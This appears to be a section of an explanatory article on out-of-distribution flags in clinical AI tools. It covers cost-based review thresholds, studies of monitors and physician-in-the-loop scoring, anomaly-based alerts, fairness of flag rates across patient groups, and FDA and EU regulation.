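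A clinic uses a low-stakes tool to predict which patients will miss an appointment, so that staff can phone them. An error costs €120, and a clerk can review a prediction for €10. An intensive care unit uses a high-stakes tool to help decide which patients can leave. An error there costs €20,000, including a value for the harm to the patient, and a review by a second doctor costs €300. In both places, a review catches half of the errors. Review breaks even when the chance of a harmful error is 10 / (0.5 × 120), or 16.7%, at the clinic and 300 / (0.5 × 20,000), or 3%, in intensive care.

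The table assumes that both tools have the same error rates and that patients' scores are spread like those of the reference set.

| Percentile of the score | Patients per 1,000 | Chance of a harmful error | Clinic: value of a review (cost €10) | Intensive care: value of a review (cost €300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90th | 900 | 1% | €0.60 | €100 |
| 90th to 95th | 50 | 4% | €2.40 | €400 |
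| 95th to 99th | 40 | 8% | €4.80 | €800 |
| Above 99th | 10 | 20% | €12 | €2,000 |

The clinic should review only patients above the 99th percentile, and the intensive care unit should review everyone above the 90th. The usual 95th percentile would be wrong for both. At that threshold, the clinic would spend €500 on reviews to save €312, and intensive care would miss a net gain of €5,000 by not reviewing the 50 patients just below it.

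The rule applies to patients near the threshold, so an average over all flagged patients can mislead. If an intensive care review cost €500, the break-even chance of a harmful error would be 5%. Reviewing the 50 patients between the 90th and 95th percentiles would then cost €25,000 and save only €20,000, even though the average chance of a harmful error among all patients above the 90th percentile is 7.2%.

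The result is just as sensitive to r as to the harm. If the second doctor caught 10% of errors instead of 50%, the break-even chance in intensive care would rise from 3% to 15%, and only the top 1% of scores would be worth reviewing. A hospital shouldn't assume r is high, because clinicians in the deferral experiment still missed needed treatments when the tool hid its wrong predictions.

Reviews can also do harm, and C should include that harm. Suppose the second doctor wrongly keeps 2% of reviewed patients in intensive care for another day, at €2,000 each. That adds about €40 to the average cost of a review and raises the break-even chance to 3.4%.

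All this assumes that harmful errors become more common as the score rises. If they were equally common at every score, each patient in the table would have a 1.6% chance of a harmful error. A review in intensive care would then be worth €162, less than it costs, wherever the hospital put the threshold.

### Thresholds for problems nobody has seen yet

To use the rule, a hospital needs error rates from past patients, but those rates may not hold for the next kind of unfamiliar patient. Research on when a classifier should decline to answer goes back to Chow in 1970, but most of it assumes that new cases resemble old ones. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they don't. They exposed each of 24 monitors for networks that classify small photographs to nine problems, such as blurred images or new kinds of object. Each monitor had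 to reject the network's wrong answers, whether or not the image was unfamiliar.

Thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on examples of the problem that would later appear. Adding a mixture of other problems was a poor substitute. When the problem isn't known in advance, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning on familiar images alone, using the network's ordinary mistakes as the errors to catch.

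They also tried the usual setting, which accepts 95% of correct predictions. It caught fewer errors than a tuned threshold but rejected fewer correct answers, and it did worse on both measures that balance the two. One of those measures is the geometric mean,

g = √(share of errors caught × share of correct predictions accepted).

This formula doesn't include costs, so it would give the clinic and the intensive care unit the same threshold. It is useful for comparing monitors but can't replace the cost rule.

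### Four responses to a flag

The cost of a flag depends on what the hospital does with it. The table compares four responses.

| Response | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Show the prediction with a warning | A few seconds of attention | Doctors ignore the warning or reject correct predictions |
| Hide the prediction | The patient loses the tool's help | Most hidden predictions may be correct, and staff may misread the gap |
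| Ask someone to check the data | A few minutes, or a repeat test | A record without errors makes a bad prediction look sound |
| Refer the patient to a second reader | The most staff time, and perhaps a delay | The reader sees the prediction first and repeats its error |

Warning doctors about every unusual patient is easy, but it achieves almost nothing if they rarely change a wrong decision because of the warning (r is close to zero).

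Checking the data for errors is often a sensible first step after a flag. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* describes a hospital where software alerted an emergency team to deteriorating patients. The software issued 7,523 alerts among 42,354 patients in about a year, and the team acted on 14.8% of them. Recording errors, mostly made by staff entering data, caused about 67% of the false alarms. The alerts were not OOD flags, but OOD scores also respond to impossible values.

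A cheap data check can also change which patients need an expensive review. Suppose checking a record in the intensive care example costs €5 and removes 30% of harmful errors. For patients between the 90th and 95th percentiles, the chance of a harmful error falls from 4% to 2.8%, just below the 3% at which a second doctor is worth the cost. Between the 95th and 99th percentiles, it falls from 8% to 5.6%, so those patients still need a second doctor. The best policy would then use two thresholds: a data check above the 90th percentile and a second doctor above the 95th.

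Hiding the prediction makes most sense when it is almost certainly meaningless, as when software for retinal photographs receives a chest X-ray. If the patient is merely unusual, the hidden prediction may well be right. A second reader is more useful if they can examine the patient or read notes that aren't available to the tool, and they should probably form an opinion before looking at the prediction.

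### Asking physicians about selected cases

Information from reviews could also improve later flags. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose *CHILD*, a method that sends no more than 5% of images to physicians and uses their answers to adjust the scores of later images. It works on top of an existing detector and requires no retraining. Unlike with the scores above, a low score means the image is unfamiliar.

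As images arrive, the software stores their scores and looks for the threshold that best separates the scores into a low group and a high group. It then prompts the physician to review images that score just above the threshold. These score high enough to pass as familiar, so an unfamiliar image among them is particularly dangerous. The physician gives a diagnosis or says whether the tool was meant for the case, and the software records the image as familiar or unfamiliar.

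Each new image is then compared with the recorded ones. If a is its similarity to the closest familiar image and b its similarity to the closest unfamiliar one, the adjusted score is

new score = old score + 0.08 × (a − b + h).

The last term, h, is 0 unless a or b is at least 0.8, in which case it is +1 if the familiar image is closer and −1 if the unfamiliar one is. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.7, the score falls by 0.008. If b is 0.9 instead, the score falls by 0.104, because the new image closely matches one that a physician has already placed outside the tool's scope.

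The table shows the results when Ye and colleagues added CHILD to the strongest existing detector they tested. The missed-image columns give the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Images | Missed before | Missed with CHILD | AUROC before | AUROC with CHILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, 4 known classes | 85% | 68% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
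| Skin, 40 known classes | 76% | 74% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Bowel tissue | 51% | 22% | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Breast tissue | 78% | 77% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Average | 73% | 60% | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement came from two of the four collections, and the detector still missed 60% of unfamiliar images on average. How CHILD selects images also seems to matter less than the answers. With randomly selected images and the same adjustments, the detector missed 63% on average, and for bowel tissue random selection missed fewer (18% instead of 22%). When the software predicted the answers itself, the detector missed 70% on average.

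The researchers took the answers from the labels that came with the images rather than from physicians, so every answer was correct and took up no physician's time. In a hospital, one mistaken answer could shift the scores of every similar image that followed. The answers also show only whether an image is within the tool's scope, not whether the prediction would have harmed the patient. A hospital that wanted to apply the cost rule would need to record both.

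### Alerts driven by anomaly scores

In the study of 4,486 heart surgery patients mentioned earlier, clinicians judged alerts based on a different kind of anomaly score. The study is much older than most work on OOD scores. Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, dates the experiment to 2009, and Hauskrecht and colleagues first published it in 2010. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest account.

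Their system scored treatment decisions, not patients. For each drug or laboratory test, a model estimated from the patient's record how likely doctors were to order it. The anomaly score was

1 − P(decision | patient's condition).

If 95% of similar patients would have received heparin, a drug that prevents clots, the system gave a score of 0.95 to leaving it out. A very unusual patient who received the expected treatment would not have triggered an alert. The system calculated the score on two consecutive days and used the lower one to avoid alerts about decisions that soon made sense.

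Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, judged 222 alerts about 100 patients. A majority of the group found 121 of the alerts (55%) useful and would have acted on 114. The share of useful alerts rose from 25% in the lowest score band to 66% in the highest. Many of the strongest alerts concerned missing laboratory tests, which the physicians tended to find more useful than alerts about drugs. But that doesn't explain the whole rise, because among the alerts about missing tests, 73% of those scoring 0.8 or more were useful, compared with 52% of the rest.

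One useful alert concerned a patient whose thyroid drug had run out after a week because nobody renewed the order. A bad one recommended heparin for a patient who was back in surgery for persistent bleeding. The bleeding appeared only in the written notes, which the system didn't use. Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict on only 59% to 80% of the alerts, depending on the pair.

Hauskrecht and colleagues compare their results with drug safety alerts, which doctors override 49% to 96% of the time. The comparison favors their system because they chose mostly high-scoring alerts for the study, and the physicians reviewed them without the interruptions of a working ward. Doctors also override some useful alerts, especially when they receive many.

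The number of alerts can be a problem even when half of them are correct. In *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, physicians judged 52% of the alerts from a similar system correct. If such a system raised one alert per patient per day on a ward of 30 patients, about 14 alerts a day would be wrong. On the same ward, an OOD score calculated once a day with a 95th percentile threshold would flag one or two ordinary patients a day, though hourly scoring could produce many more flags.

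Some systems of this kind have alerted doctors at work. *Clinical decision support for atypical orders* (Woods, Mulherin and colleagues, 2013) describes one that warned physicians as they placed unusual orders for any of five drugs, including heparin and potassium. The review *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era* lists another system that produced few alerts and led doctors to change later orders.

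### Who gets the flags

Patients from groups that were rare in the training data are likely to get more flags. In the 2023 intensive care benchmark, the best detector trained only on white patients would have flagged about 11% of patients of other ethnicities, compared with 5% of white patients.

A higher flag rate can help or harm a group of patients, depending on what the hospital does after a flag. Suppose a hospital scores 900 patients from a well-represented group and 100 from a rare one. It flags 36 of the first group (4%) and 14 of the second (14%), for the expected overall rate of 5%. If the hospital hides flagged predictions, patients in the rare group lose the tool's help three and a half times as often. If it refers flagged patients to a second reader instead, those in the rare group get more expert attention but may wait longer.

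The hospital could set a separate threshold for each group so that both have a flag rate of 5%. The rare group would then get five flags instead of 14. But if the model is wrong for 30% of the nine patients who lose their flags, about three wrong predictions would appear without a warning. The model would be no more accurate than before, and the equal flag rates would make the problem harder to notice.

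A fairer approach is to compare the two groups' error rates at each score and apply the cost rule to both. If harmful errors are twice as common in the rare group at the 90th percentile, more of that group's cases should be reviewed. These patients may still face more delays, and the extra reviews don't address the cause. The lasting remedy is to collect data from more of these patients and improve the model.

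### What a hospital would have to show

A hospital that calls the score a safeguard is claiming that it prevents harm, and an AUROC for detecting unfamiliar patients is not enough to support that claim. The hospital should start by counting the errors caught and missed in each score band, as the Dutch researchers measured general performance in each band.

In the intensive care example, the tool makes about 16 harmful errors per 1,000 patients. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, about seven of these errors are in flagged patients, and reviewers catch half of those. The score is well worth having at these costs, but it prevents only 22% of the harmful errors, and more than half of them occur in patients who are never flagged.

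The count has to come from many of the hospital's own patients. If the hospital scored 10,000 patients, about 500 would fall between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and 20 of those would have a harmful error. The true rate could plausibly be from 2.6% to 6.1%. The break-even rate is 3%, so even 10,000 patients wouldn't be enough to decide whether to review this band. It's best to collect these figures before the flags go live.

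Once the flags are visible, the hospital should track how many appear. With 1,000 ordinary patients a month and a 95th percentile threshold, chance alone would usually produce between 37 and 63 flags. If 90 appear in a month, the hospital should look for a cause, such as a new laboratory machine or a new group of patients. A steady rate is less informative, because outcomes can change while the patients look the same. The hospital should also track flag rates and model errors for each patient group.

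Showing that the flags help patients is the hardest part. A hospital could test this by calculating the score for everyone but showing the flag for only a random half of the patients who qualify. Comparing flagged with unflagged patients would mislead, because the two groups differ to begin with. If reviews cut harmful errors among qualifying patients from 7.2% to 3.6%, the trial would need about 600 of these patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means scoring about 12,000 patients, which probably requires several hospitals. The trial should also record how many hours doctors spend on reviews.

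### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, is still studying how to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Its page *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists this as a research project and warns that OOD data can lead to unexpected outputs. The page doesn't recommend a threshold or require developers to provide an OOD score.

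The FDA also drafted guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency expects developers to test performance across representative populations, address bias and monitor for drift after release. The FDA had earlier listed the final version as a second-tier priority, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

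FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked what triggers a closer assessment of a device, and how people define and respond to a decline in performance. A hospital faces similar questions when it sets a threshold. The request states that it is not guidance. In August 2026, the agency asked for views on how to monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. It requires makers to design these devices so that the people overseeing them can understand the devices' limits, watch for automation bias and disregard an output. These duties had not yet taken effect for medical devices in late 2026, and they don't require an OOD score.

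On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.
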